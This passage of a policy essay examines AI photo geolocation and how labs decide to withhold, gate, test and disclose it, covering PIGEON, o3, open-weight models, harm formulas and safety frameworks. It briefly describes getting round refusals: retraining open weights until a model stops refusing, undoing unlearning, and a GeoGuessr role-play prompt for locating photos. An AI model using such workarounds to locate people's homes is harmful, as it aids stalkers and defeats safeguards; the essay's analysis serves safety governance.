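Believing that someone else will do it anyway can also help make it true. Hill interviewed many of the people who developed face recognition, and told UVA Law that everyone in the chain assumed someone else would deal with the social consequences. If each developer continues because the others will, the ability arrives sooner than it would if some of them stopped.

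### From PIGEON to chatbots

Photo geolocation went from a withheld model to a public product much faster. In 2023 three Stanford graduate students, Lukas Haas, Michal Skreta and Silas Alberti, built PIGEON as a class project. They further trained CLIP on about 500,000 Street View images. KQED reports that PIGEON named the right country 95% of the time and beat Trevor Rainbolt, a well-known GeoGuessr player, in several rounds.

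It also worked on private photos. A reporter gave it five unpublished pictures from an old trip across America. It placed a Yellowstone campsite within about 35 miles and a San Francisco street within a few blocks, but mistook the Snake River Canyon in Idaho for a gorge in New Zealand. The students kept the full model private because of privacy risks, but published a paper explaining their method.

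Three students had done this with half a million images, which strongly supported the first premise. Their success made Stanley wonder what Google could do, and he expected the technology to become widely available. Google had 220 billion Street View images at the time, but its own feature for estimating where a photo was taken used only about a million landmarks.

It did so within about two years. Graylark launched GeoSpy in 2024 and let anyone open an account, and by April 2025 every ChatGPT subscriber could use o3 to locate photos. The students' decision may have protected some people during that time, but it did little to slow the technology.

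Face search took longer largely because someone had to set out to build it, and most companies had reasons to avoid the database and the lawsuits that came with it. Every developer whose models can infer location from a landscape would have to make a deliberate effort to keep geolocation off the market. The second premise is therefore especially likely to hold for an untargeted capability.

### When anyone can download the model

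OpenAI can withdraw o3 or add a filter to ChatGPT, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Those copies also lack any classifier that the developer ran on its own servers.

A model released with its weights still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but someone who has the weights can train it further on examples of helpful answers until it stops refusing. Retraining can also undo most unlearning. Filtering the training data withstands retraining better, but it is poorly suited to geography.

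The inability to recall a model is costly when its effects are uncertain. Suppose a developer thinks a release has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of net good a year and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of net harm, and will find out which after one year. Over ten years, releasing the weights has an expected value of

10 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 20

If the developer offers the model only on its own servers, the first year has the same expected value of 2. The developer can then withdraw the model if it proves harmful, so the other nine years are worth 9 × 0.8 × 10 = 72, for a total of 74. Being able to withdraw the model is worth 54 units here, and open weights would have to bring at least that much extra benefit to compensate. The advantage shrinks if a rival has already published similar weights, because withdrawing the hosted model would then prevent less harm.

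That is now the situation with geolocation. In Anthropic's photo test, Kimi K3 placed about seven photos within a kilometre for every ten that the best model did. If harm were proportional to that share, r would be about 0.7, and a lab that withheld the best model for ten years would prevent three years' worth of harm. Open-weight models came even closer to closed models on text, where Anthropic found the Chinese model GLM 5.2 almost exactly as accurate as Sonnet 5. The company warns that the gap between open and closed models "should not be mistaken for safety". It has an interest in saying this because it sells closed models, but its figures support the warning.

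The true value of r may be lower, because many people who would misuse a chatbot won't look for a replacement. A jealous man who asks ChatGPT on impulse may give up if it refuses, though a determined stalker probably won't. The largest open-weight models also need more computing power than a home computer has, although hosting companies can run them for a fee.

State agencies are better at finding substitutes. Axios reported that some users moved to open-source models when Anthropic blocked them. They had apparently preferred Claude, so the switch probably made their work somewhat slower or worse, but a security service, unlike a local reporter, can hire engineers to make up the difference.

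### Failure, delay and a change of hands

People who say that withholding "doesn't work" may mean that it never prevents harm, that it only postpones harm, or that it leaves the ability with a different group of people. These claims have different implications for a lab, and some have better evidence than others.

The history of face search is evidence that withholding a capability sometimes works. Fifteen years after Schmidt's statement, a stranger's face is still much harder to look up than a stranger's name. Anyone determined enough can do it with PimEyes, but they have to know about the site, and it charges for its plans. A search built into Google or Facebook would have given the ability to billions of people, including many who would never have looked for it.

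There is good evidence that withholding a capability delays harm, but the length of the delay varies widely. The delay lasted years for face search, which required an expensive database and exposed its makers to lawsuits. For geolocation, it lasted two years at most, because models that companies were building anyway developed the ability. A delay that short also helps less with photos than with software flaws, which companies can fix in the meantime.

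There is also strong evidence that withholding an ability changes who has it. When Google and Facebook stayed out of face search, Clearview built its business around the police, and people outside government were left with PimEyes. Blind people, who had some of the best reasons to want face recognition, got neither Google's version nor Facebook's. Big companies would also have been easier to regulate than Clearview.

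The same could happen with location. If the leading labs blocked geolocation, police forces could still buy Raven, and anyone with the skill or money could run Kimi K3. Families with old photos and reporters without technical help would lose the most convenient tool. Many casual stalkers would lose it too, and a lab would have to weigh that benefit against the loss to everyone else.

Open-weight models have already made a certain level of geolocation accuracy available to anyone, so labs can now delay only the spread of improvements beyond it. If a lab's next model could reliably trace a photo to the exact house, rivals might not match it for a year or more, and nobody could download it unless the lab published the weights or someone stole them.

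## How to evaluate the decision

A lab can decide whether to suppress, gate or release an ability only if it knows that the ability exists. Large labs already test whether their models can help with biological weapons, but no lab writes a test for an ability it hasn't thought of.

### Finding an ability nobody looked for

OpenAI recognised this problem early. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version of its main safety policy, included a plan to search for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified yet.

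The simplest way to search is open-ended probing, in which testers give a model varied material and see what it can do. Radford and colleagues noticed CLIP's place recognition in roughly this way. Testers could be more systematic by showing a model thousands of assorted photos, asking "What can you tell me about this?" and having people check every specific claim. If the model keeps naming the right town, or the right illness, the lab has found something to investigate. However, testers can easily miss an ability that few prompts reveal. If only one prompt in 10,000 would reveal it, the chance that 1,000 prompts include at least one such prompt is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%.

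A lab can also test intermediate versions of a model during development. In August 2026, a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its policy. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical.

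The early warning worked because OpenAI already had cybersecurity tests. Repeating a fixed set of tests catches sudden jumps in the abilities they cover, but it would miss photo geolocation unless someone had added a test for it. Testing early also gives a lab more options. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. At that stage, a lab could still drop training tasks that resemble GeoGuessr.

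Labs could extend the list by inviting outside testers from groups that the ability might hurt. A worker at a domestic violence shelter might think to test photos of the view from a kitchen window, which an engineer might never consider. No lab appears to have documented inviting such groups to test photo geolocation before a release. The nearest case involves people affected by a restriction rather than an ability. Blind users of Be My Eyes showed OpenAI what they lost when its system blurred faces.

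Luo and colleagues tested o3's geolocation soon after its release. In an early version of their study, they gave the model 50 Street View scenes of people outside private homes, with the faces blurred, and it placed 60% of the scenes within a mile of their true location. They pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on o3 had not analysed this risk. The 60% figure probably overstates how well a real attack would work, because the researchers tried several prompts on each photo and kept the most accurate answer, which a stalker couldn't identify without already knowing the address.

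Finally, a lab can watch how people use the model. Anthropic built its classifiers for weapons development after finding that people were misusing Claude for that work. Graylark had a clearer warning when GeoSpy users asked on the company's chat server for help stalking women. But a lab using this method finds a danger only after someone has tried to exploit it, and it can't easily recognize a stalker who just asks "Where is this?"

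Outside testers are probably the most useful addition to what labs already do to find abilities they did not aim for. A lab's own staff choose both the prompts for probing a model and the tests for each version, so the two methods tend to miss the same things.

### From a location to an injury

Once a lab has found an ability, it can measure how accurate the model is, but harm also depends on who has the photo and what they do next. Grainge and colleagues similarly argue that risk comes partly from the society in which people develop, use and regulate a model.

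For photo geolocation, the extra harm in a year is roughly

H = (A₁p₁ − A₀p₀) · c · s

Here A₁ is the number of people who, with the model available, try to locate someone to hurt or harass them, and p₁ is the share who succeed. A₀ and p₀ are the same quantities without the model. The variable c is the chance that a successful search leads to contact, and s is the average severity of what follows.

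Suppose 2,000 people a year already try to find someone's location from a photo, and 20% succeed. The model raises the success rate to 25%, and 2% of those who find the location go there. If the same 2,000 people try, the model adds 100 successful searches and two visits a year. If it makes searching so easy that 10,000 people try, it adds 2,100 successful searches and 42 visits. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but it adds 21 times as many victims in the second.

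Each part of the formula needs a different kind of study.

| Question | Possible study | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many people try? | Review a sample of location requests; ask victims' services how stalkers found people | Harmful requests often look ordinary |
| Does the model help them? | Controlled trial with and without the model | Needs many photos from people who consent |
| Does a location lead to contact? | Police and victims' service records; searches for volunteers' homes | Records may not say how the offender found the address |
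| How bad is the result? | Medical and court records; interviews with survivors | Fear and forced moves are hard to compare with physical injuries |

The second question is the easiest to answer with an experiment. In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without a model and compare how often they succeed. For geolocation, volunteers could provide photos taken at their homes and agree to let participants look for the addresses. Both groups would have a search engine and online maps, but only one would have the model.

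No lab appears to have published such a trial for photo geolocation. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests "do not measure uplift directly". The later and larger test by Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much GPT-5 helps people either, because it compared untrained people using web search (6% within 564 metres) with GPT-5 working alone (17.4%). People using GPT-5 might do better than the model by checking its guess against Street View, or a wrong guess might lead them to spend an hour searching the wrong town.

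The trial wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

attempts. If the true success rates were 17.4% and 6%, that would be about 120 attempts per group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 23.7% against 16.7%, would take about 510. The trial would need more if each participant tried several photos, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. This is still modest compared with the laboratory studies that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the successor to the 2023 version, lists among its possible tests for biology.

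Researchers could give a participant the model's guess and an hour with Street View to find a volunteer's front door, since it would be unethical to let a stalker find a real victim. The test would show how useful a guess with an error of 500 metres is in a dense city or a small village.

### How much does one more model add?

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. In Anthropic's photo test, Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of photos within 1 km, and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, placed 16.7%. Releasing Mythos Preview would therefore let people place about 70 more of every 1,000 similar photos within 1 km.

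Mythos Preview would add at least seven percentage points, or 70 photos per 1,000, because a user can try both it and Kimi K3. It would add only those 70 if it located every photo that Kimi K3 did. If the models succeeded on completely different photos, it would add all 237 that it located, although the user would still have to work out which model to believe. The actual number is probably closer to 70, since both models should do best on photos with clear clues.

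The difference also depends on how close a guess has to be. The models' median errors were 37 km and 385 km, so Mythos Preview may add much more for someone trying to find out which city a former partner has moved to.

The baseline, meaning the tool or person used for comparison, matters even more. Anthropic didn't test people on its photos, so the 6% from Luo and colleagues has to serve as a rough substitute, though it comes from different photos and a smaller radius.

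| Baseline | Baseline success | What Mythos Preview adds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 18.0% | 5.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 7.0 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 9.9% | 13.8 points |
| Untrained person with a search engine | About 6% | About 18 points |

A lab can make its model look much less dangerous by comparing it with a strong rival. If every lab does this, the total risk can rise a long way without any lab breaking its own rule. Suppose four rival labs release models with the scores of Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Opus 5 and Mythos Preview, in that order. Each lab releases its model only if it raises the success rate by no more than 7 percentage points over the best tool already available. The first model adds 3.9 points to what a person can do with a search engine, and the others add 6.8, 1.3 and 5.7. All four pass, but together they raise the success rate from 6% to 23.7%.

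A fixed baseline prevents this. If the same 7-point limit were always measured from the 6% that people manage with a search engine, the second model would add 10.7 points and fail. OpenAI applies a similar test when it decides which risks to track, asking whether people could already cause the harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

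But a fixed baseline doesn't show how much harm a lab can prevent today, when a determined stalker can switch to Kimi K3. A lab should measure risk against both a fixed baseline, to see how much all the labs have added together, and a current one, to see how much of that risk it can still prevent.

Both companies' policies let them consider rivals' releases under certain conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. These conditions apply only to the catastrophic risks covered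 by each policy, which don't include photo geolocation.

### Do the labs' frameworks cover privacy?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve AI developers have published safety policies. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm and needs stronger safeguards.

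OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk has to meet five criteria to be tracked, and photo geolocation arguably meets four of them. A photo could plausibly lead to an attack, researchers can measure the ability, untrained people couldn't locate photos so cheaply in 2021, and the harm can include murder, which is irreversible. It fails the fifth, severity, because OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that used the model to hunt down thousands of opponents might cause that much harm, but stalkers almost certainly would not.

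OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to product rules and investigations of misuse. It could handle geolocation the same way, but product rules don't commit the company to act when a test score reaches a certain level.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers only the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires every signatory to examine, and privacy isn't one of them. Its examples of severe harm are much smaller, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A hundred murders by a hundred stalkers still wouldn't match the example, because each would be a separate incident.

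Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage human control, and automated research. It leaves other risks to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The company measured photo geolocation anyway, but no result would have required it to add safeguards. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, required stronger safeguards for Astra once the company decided the model had reached the Critical level.

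Privacy doesn't appear to be a tracked risk at Google DeepMind either. The company's 2025 framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI-driven research and misaligned AI. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some of these areas, according to an update to a post by Google DeepMind (2025). The company could add a similar level for geolocation if it decided that the risk belonged in the framework. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement.

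The EU code itself comes closest to covering privacy. Besides examining those four risks, signatories have to list other possible systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must consider several types, including risks to public security and fundamental rights. A signatory should therefore at least consider whether its model could help people track others, but it has to assess that risk and keep it at an acceptable level only if it decides the risk is systemic.

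Civil society groups raised a related problem with an earlier draft in a joint letter published by the digital rights group CDT (2025). They objected that one commitment applied only to risks companies had identified themselves, and pointed out that an international scientific report already listed privacy violations among the established harms of general-purpose AI.

### Data protection impact assessments

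The data protection impact assessment required by the EU's GDPR suits photo geolocation better. A controller must carry one out before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and plans safeguards. If the risk would remain high despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

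A serious danger to a small group, such as women who have fled violent partners, can be enough, since there is no minimum number of deaths. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives. A lab could meet that duty by asking shelters and survivors' groups to test its chatbot before release.

The assessment doesn't require accuracy tests, controlled trials or numerical thresholds, so a lab could write a long, reassuring one without learning much about its model. It also covers only processing the lab is responsible for, which probably excludes photos that strangers process with downloaded weights. The assessment would work better if labs combined its focus on individual victims with the measurements in their safety frameworks.

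### A procedure with thresholds set in advance

UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific measures at each one and be ready to pause if those measures aren't in place. It is easier to choose a threshold fairly before anyone knows which models will cross it. Applied to photo geolocation, the procedure could work like this:

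1. Describe the harm and the victim. "Geolocation" is too broad, but "an untrained person finds the home of someone hiding from them" is something a lab can study.
2. Choose a measure and thresholds before the final training run. The measure could be how often untrained people get within 500 metres of a volunteer's home with the chatbot, minus how often a similar group does so with a search engine.
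3. Run a cheap automated test on versions of the model during training, with refusals switched off and the product's usual tools switched on. If the scores are high enough to cause concern, run the human trial before release.
4. Use the fixed baseline to decide which threshold the model has crossed. Then compare it with the best downloadable model to estimate how much harm a restriction would prevent.
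5. Choose the mildest restriction that brings the result back below the threshold, repeat the trial with it in place, and estimate what legitimate users would lose.
6. Set a date to review the decision, and review it sooner if a rival publishes a stronger model or someone misuses the ability in a new way.

The thresholds might be:

| Extra success over a search engine | Response |
|---|---|
| Under 2 points | Open release, with monitoring |
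| 2 to 10 points | Vaguer answers about photos that seem to show a home |
| Over 10 points | Precise answers about homes only for approved users |
| Over 10 points, and testers easily get around the gate | No precise answers about homes until the gate works |

These numbers are only examples, but a lab could use the harm formula to choose its own. If 100,000 people a year tried to find someone's home for a harmful purpose, and 1% of those who succeeded went there, each extra percentage point in the success rate would add ten visits a year. A threshold of 10 points would then mean accepting up to 100 extra visits a year before gating the ability. Someone at the lab would have to argue that the benefits justified those visits.

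No published trial provides the figure that the procedure needs. In the closest comparison, Luo and colleagues found a difference of 11.4 points between GPT-5 and untrained people, which would just cross the highest threshold of 10 points. But their photos included many public places, and the models did worse on homes, so the figure could fall below 10 points, and the milder response in the second row would then be the right one. Mythos Preview, a much newer model, might raise the figure above 10 points again.

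Step 4 would then favour a narrow restriction. Because Kimi K3 is so close behind, a restriction by one lab would mainly stop people who act on impulse. That benefit might justify giving vague answers about private homes, but it would hardly justify doing so for every street and field.

A more basic objection to the procedure is that a company can change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The February 2026 version separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, because it feared that a careful developer would fall behind while less careful ones carried on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that defends the change, says that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the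 AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave promises in place that the company won't keep. According to Axios, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds.

Companies may also disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A controlled trial of photo geolocation should be easier to interpret, but the lab would still choose the photos, participants and time limit.

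Another weakness of thresholds for particular abilities is that a lab can't set one for an ability it doesn't know about. It could instead set thresholds for harms, such as an untrained person using the model to find, identify or impersonate a stranger. A threshold for finding people would have covered photo geolocation even if nobody had expected chatbots to be capable of it. But the lab could still relax that threshold soon after its best model exceeded it.

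## What labs disclose, and what they should

A lab that finds an ability in its model also has to decide what to tell people about it. OpenAI mostly left it to its customers to tell people about photo geolocation.

### How people found out about o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. Both could crop, rotate and enlarge parts of an image while working on an answer. OpenAI described this in a launch post, but heise online noted in *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* that the post did not explicitly mention locating photos. By the next day, users had discovered that the models could do this, and the news site TechCrunch reported that "reverse location search" had become a trend on social media. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025), a popular method was to ask ChatGPT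 to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr.

The next day, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) described a test on eight photos by the site's staff. ChatGPT recognised a hillside in Medellín and correctly guessed that the photographer had been riding in a cable car. It placed a Birmingham cemetery in the wrong part of England. PetaPixel counted five of the eight answers as correct, apparently including one in Athens that was a mile off, but not one in Prague that was a 12-minute walk from the right spot. OpenAI had published no accuracy figures, so anyone judging the risk had to rely on tests like this one and on screenshots, and people mostly share screenshots of successes.

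ChatGPT could locate photos before the trend began. TechCrunch also tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024, and Tom's Hardware reports that the older model gave the same correct answer as o3 "more often than not". A stalker could therefore have used ChatGPT this way for months before most people heard it was possible.

In a reply to TechCrunch that PetaPixel reprinted, OpenAI said the new models' visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful in areas such as accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response". The company said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse of its privacy policies.

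The statement presented location as a benefit, but the safeguards it described mostly do not address location. A rule against identifying people does not cover a user who uploads a picture of a house and asks "Where is this?" Training the model to refuse requests for private information might have covered that question, but in Luo and colleagues' later test, o3 gave a usable address for roughly four photos in five. Monitoring was the only listed safeguard that clearly applied, and it works poorly against someone who needs only one answer.

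A month later, OpenAI was showing off the ability. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) quotes an OpenAI official saying the company was still in the very early stages of "figuring out what these models can do". That was probably true, and it's a good reason for the company to tell the public what it has and hasn't tested.

### What OpenAI's system cards cover

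A system card is a document a lab publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI (2025) published a 33-page system card on the day it launched o3, but the card doesn't mention working out where a photo was taken. Most of it concerns biological weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. The closest test to geolocation measured whether the models would name people in photos. o3 refused every straightforward request and 95% of those designed to trick it, compared with 88% for o4-mini and 77% for the older o1.

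OpenAI had also hired outside testers to look for dangerous responses to images. They compared answers from several anonymised models side by side and picked the least safe. A tester may well have asked where a photo was taken, but readers can't tell because OpenAI published only an overall ranking of the models.

The omission is odd because OpenAI had tested geolocation two years earlier, when the ability was much weaker, and warned of the privacy risk in its card for GPT-4 with vision. The card gave no score, but it made the ability public, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported the warning.

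Perhaps nobody at OpenAI had the job of testing photo geolocation. The o3 system card was the first that OpenAI wrote under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, and much of the testing in the card follows the three risks tracked there, which don't include geolocation. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to hide the ability, since it sold it to every ChatGPT subscriber.

Later cards have a similar gap. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how safely the model responds to forbidden requests that combine text and images. Asking where a photo was taken is not usually forbidden, so a model could get a perfect score on this test and still give strangers' addresses to anyone who asked.

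OpenAI publishes scores for requests involving personal data. On a set of difficult conversations, it judged 92% of o3's answers to be safe, and 93.2% of those from ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online. But each score combines all of its privacy categories. If some of the requests involved finding a person's home, ChatGPT agent could be worse than o3 at refusing them and still have the higher overall score.

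OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains more of the company's reasoning. It says that OpenAI had begun training models to judge how dangerous an answer would be instead of guessing what the user intends. The model can then answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. The card's examples are biology and cybersecurity. With one more sentence about location, users would have known whether to expect the name of a town or a street address.

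The cards are also too vague to show whether a lab aimed for the ability. For o3, OpenAI listed its data sources as public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on what they disclose, quotes that passage and gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquired its data. Daniel Kang suspects that o3 was trained on tasks resembling GeoGuessr, but readers can't check this from OpenAI's list.

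Outsiders have run their own geolocation tests. GIJN reports that when Bellingcat repeated its test with the beach at Noordwijk, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 Thinking placed it in France, while Google's AI Mode became the first system to name the right town. A test on one beach can't show whether models in general are getting better or worse. OpenAI could have shown this for its own models by running the same few thousand photos through each new one and publishing the results.

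### What Anthropic published

Anthropic did almost exactly that on 10 September 2026. Its report on locating photos and people, cited in earlier sections, is the fullest account of this ability from any lab. Anthropic published median errors and the share of photos placed within a kilometre, included results for a competitor's open-weight model, and admitted that it had no human results for the same photos. It also linked the tests to evidence that people were misusing Claude for surveillance.

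However, the report came five months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview and three months after the public first got Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't seem to have restricted Fable 5's knowledge of places, so people could probably use it to locate photos well before they could read how accurate it was.

Anthropic suspects that models would locate the people in its tweet test more accurately without the limits it set on searching and profiling, but it has held back from testing this, writing that it wanted to be "cautious about if and how to further probe this hypothesis". That caution is reasonable, because a successful test would show how to stalk people. But it also means that nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how accurately a determined person could locate someone with these models. The published list of limits already gives such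 a person a few things to try.

The report has much less on what Anthropic did about the ability. The company writes that such capabilities may affect "how models should be trained, safeguarded, and released", but it doesn't explain whether they affected the release of Mythos 5. It mentions new classifiers but doesn't make clear whether any of them covers photo location. It reports that the model places 23% of photos within a kilometre but gives no refusal rate, so a woman hiding from her former husband can't tell whether Claude would locate her photos for him.

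### How a gate hides an ability

Clearview kept its face search secret from the public while hundreds of law enforcement agencies used it, until the New York Times described the company in January 2020. The people in its database had no way of finding out they were in it, because they couldn't get an account.

Anyone with a subscription could try o3, so the public soon learned roughly what it could do. The public can't learn about an ability this way when a lab restricts access to it. A lab that restricts an ability therefore has a stronger duty to announce it than one that releases it to everyone, even though its customers would find secrecy more convenient.

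### Does an announcement help stalkers?

One reason to disclose a capability is that people can then protect themselves from it. After the o3 trend, PC Gamer advised readers to be more careful about how much they posted, especially publicly. Someone with a reason to hide could stop posting pictures of her street, or ask friends not to. Regulators also need to know about a capability before they can investigate it. The British and Australian investigation of Clearview and the lawsuit that ended its private sales both began within six months of the newspaper article.

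The case against is that an announcement is also an advertisement. A jealous man may never have thought of giving a chatbot his former girlfriend's holiday photos until he read that it could locate them. Suppose an announcement increases the number of people who try to find someone by a fraction a, and the precautions people take reduce the success rate by a fraction b. The number of people found is then multiplied by

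(1 + a)(1 − b)

If the announcement leads a quarter more people to try, precautions have to cut the success rate by more than 20% for the announcement to help. That could be difficult, because people can't take back photos that strangers have already saved. If 70% of the photos that stalkers use are old ones, precautions would have to prevent more than two thirds of the successes with new photos.

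Software companies face an easier version of this problem, because they can fix a flaw once someone announces it. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know whether or how AI could give defenders a similar advantage in privacy.

But disclosure does less to advertise an ability if the news will spread anyway. Within a day of o3's release, users were publicizing its skill at locating photos, and nothing in OpenAI's system card could have made much difference to how many stalkers heard about it. OpenAI could only have added what the viral posts lacked, such as how often the answers were wrong and what the company would do about misuse. The argument that disclosure advertises an ability is weak when anyone can try it. The argument is stronger when nobody outside the lab has noticed the ability, though a lab that is about to sell the model can't keep the secret for long.

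### What to publish and what to hold back

Labs can disclose part of what they know about an ability: that it exists, how strong it is, how to draw it out, and why they responded to it as they did.

Once a model is on sale, a lab reveals very little by saying that an ability exists. Disclosing how strong the ability is helps stalkers slightly more, since a good score suggests that it's worth trying. But the people at risk need that information, and so do journalists, who might otherwise trust a model that is wrong most of the time. Regulators also need figures for successive models to tell whether a problem is growing.

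Instructions for drawing out an ability are the riskiest thing to publish, although some are worthless. Goedecke found that a famous prompt for locating photos with o3 didn't work. But Wang and colleagues found a reliable way around a model's refusals, and publishing such a method helps the people the refusals were meant to stop. A lab that discovers one should share the wording only with its own staff and outside testers, but publish how often it works. Without that figure, a high refusal rate would give people false confidence.

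Publishing the reasons for a decision gives a stalker almost no help, and it lets everyone else check whether those reasons still hold. In 2023, OpenAI explained that GPT-4 with vision usually couldn't locate a photo more precisely than the city, so anyone could later see that this reason for not worrying no longer applied. The o3 system card gave no reason, so there was nothing to check.

### Present duties to report

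Few of the rules on AI disclosure apply to a harm as small as one person finding another.

| Duty | What the lab reports | Does it reach a single stalking case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, model report | Systemic risks, tests and safeguards, sent to the EU's AI Office | Only if the lab decides that the risk is systemic |
| EU code of practice, incident report | A death or serious injury linked to the model | Yes, but only after the harm |
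| California's SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk, published at release | No |
| White House commitments | Outside auditors, with standards still to come | Unclear |

The EU code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. By the time a lab that has signed it releases a model the code covers, the lab must send the AI Office a report explaining which systemic risks it examined and why it considers them acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, which the lab can shorten to protect its safeguards and trade secrets.

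Incident reports cover smaller-scale harms. Under the code, a serious incident can be the death of one person, serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a man used a chatbot to find his former wife from a photo and then killed her, the lab would have to report it, but it would first have to learn that its model was involved. Police investigating the murder may not think to search his chats for a question about a photo.

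SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack. Stalking falls far below these thresholds. Developers must also publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. This requirement might lead a developer to publish a rule against tracking people, but not a measurement of how well the model can do it.

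The newest commitments are American and voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could require auditors to look at privacy, but an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own safety policy would usually not cover photo location, because most of those policies don't mention it.

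The GDPR's impact assessments fit the problem better, but companies don't have to publish them, so the people at risk may never see one.

### Outsiders inside the labs

Outside evaluators could tell the public what a lab leaves out, if the lab lets them. METR had 15 days to test early versions of OpenAI's o3. Its work was still restricted in June 2026. METR (2026) noted at the top of its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Readers of such a report can't know whether those teams removed anything.

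Both companies loosened these terms that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

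These terms are clearly better than needing approval for the whole text. The remaining limits could still matter for an ability like photo geolocation, because an unpublished test score might count as confidential and a wait of a few weeks could delay bad news until after a model's launch. An assessor could reduce the damage by marking redactions and stating what kind of information they cover.

A bigger limitation is what the assessors look for. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders. Yet each of its embedded assessors works within an agreed scope, and none of the four organisations specialises in stalking or domestic violence. METR's staff at Anthropic might still come across a geolocation problem if their access is broad enough.

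### A disclosure for photo geolocation

A useful disclosure could fit on a page or two of the system card. The lab should publish it on the day of release, before users start making a game of the ability, and say which tests it hasn't finished. The hypothetical example below is for Mythos 5 and uses Anthropic's published information where it exists.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
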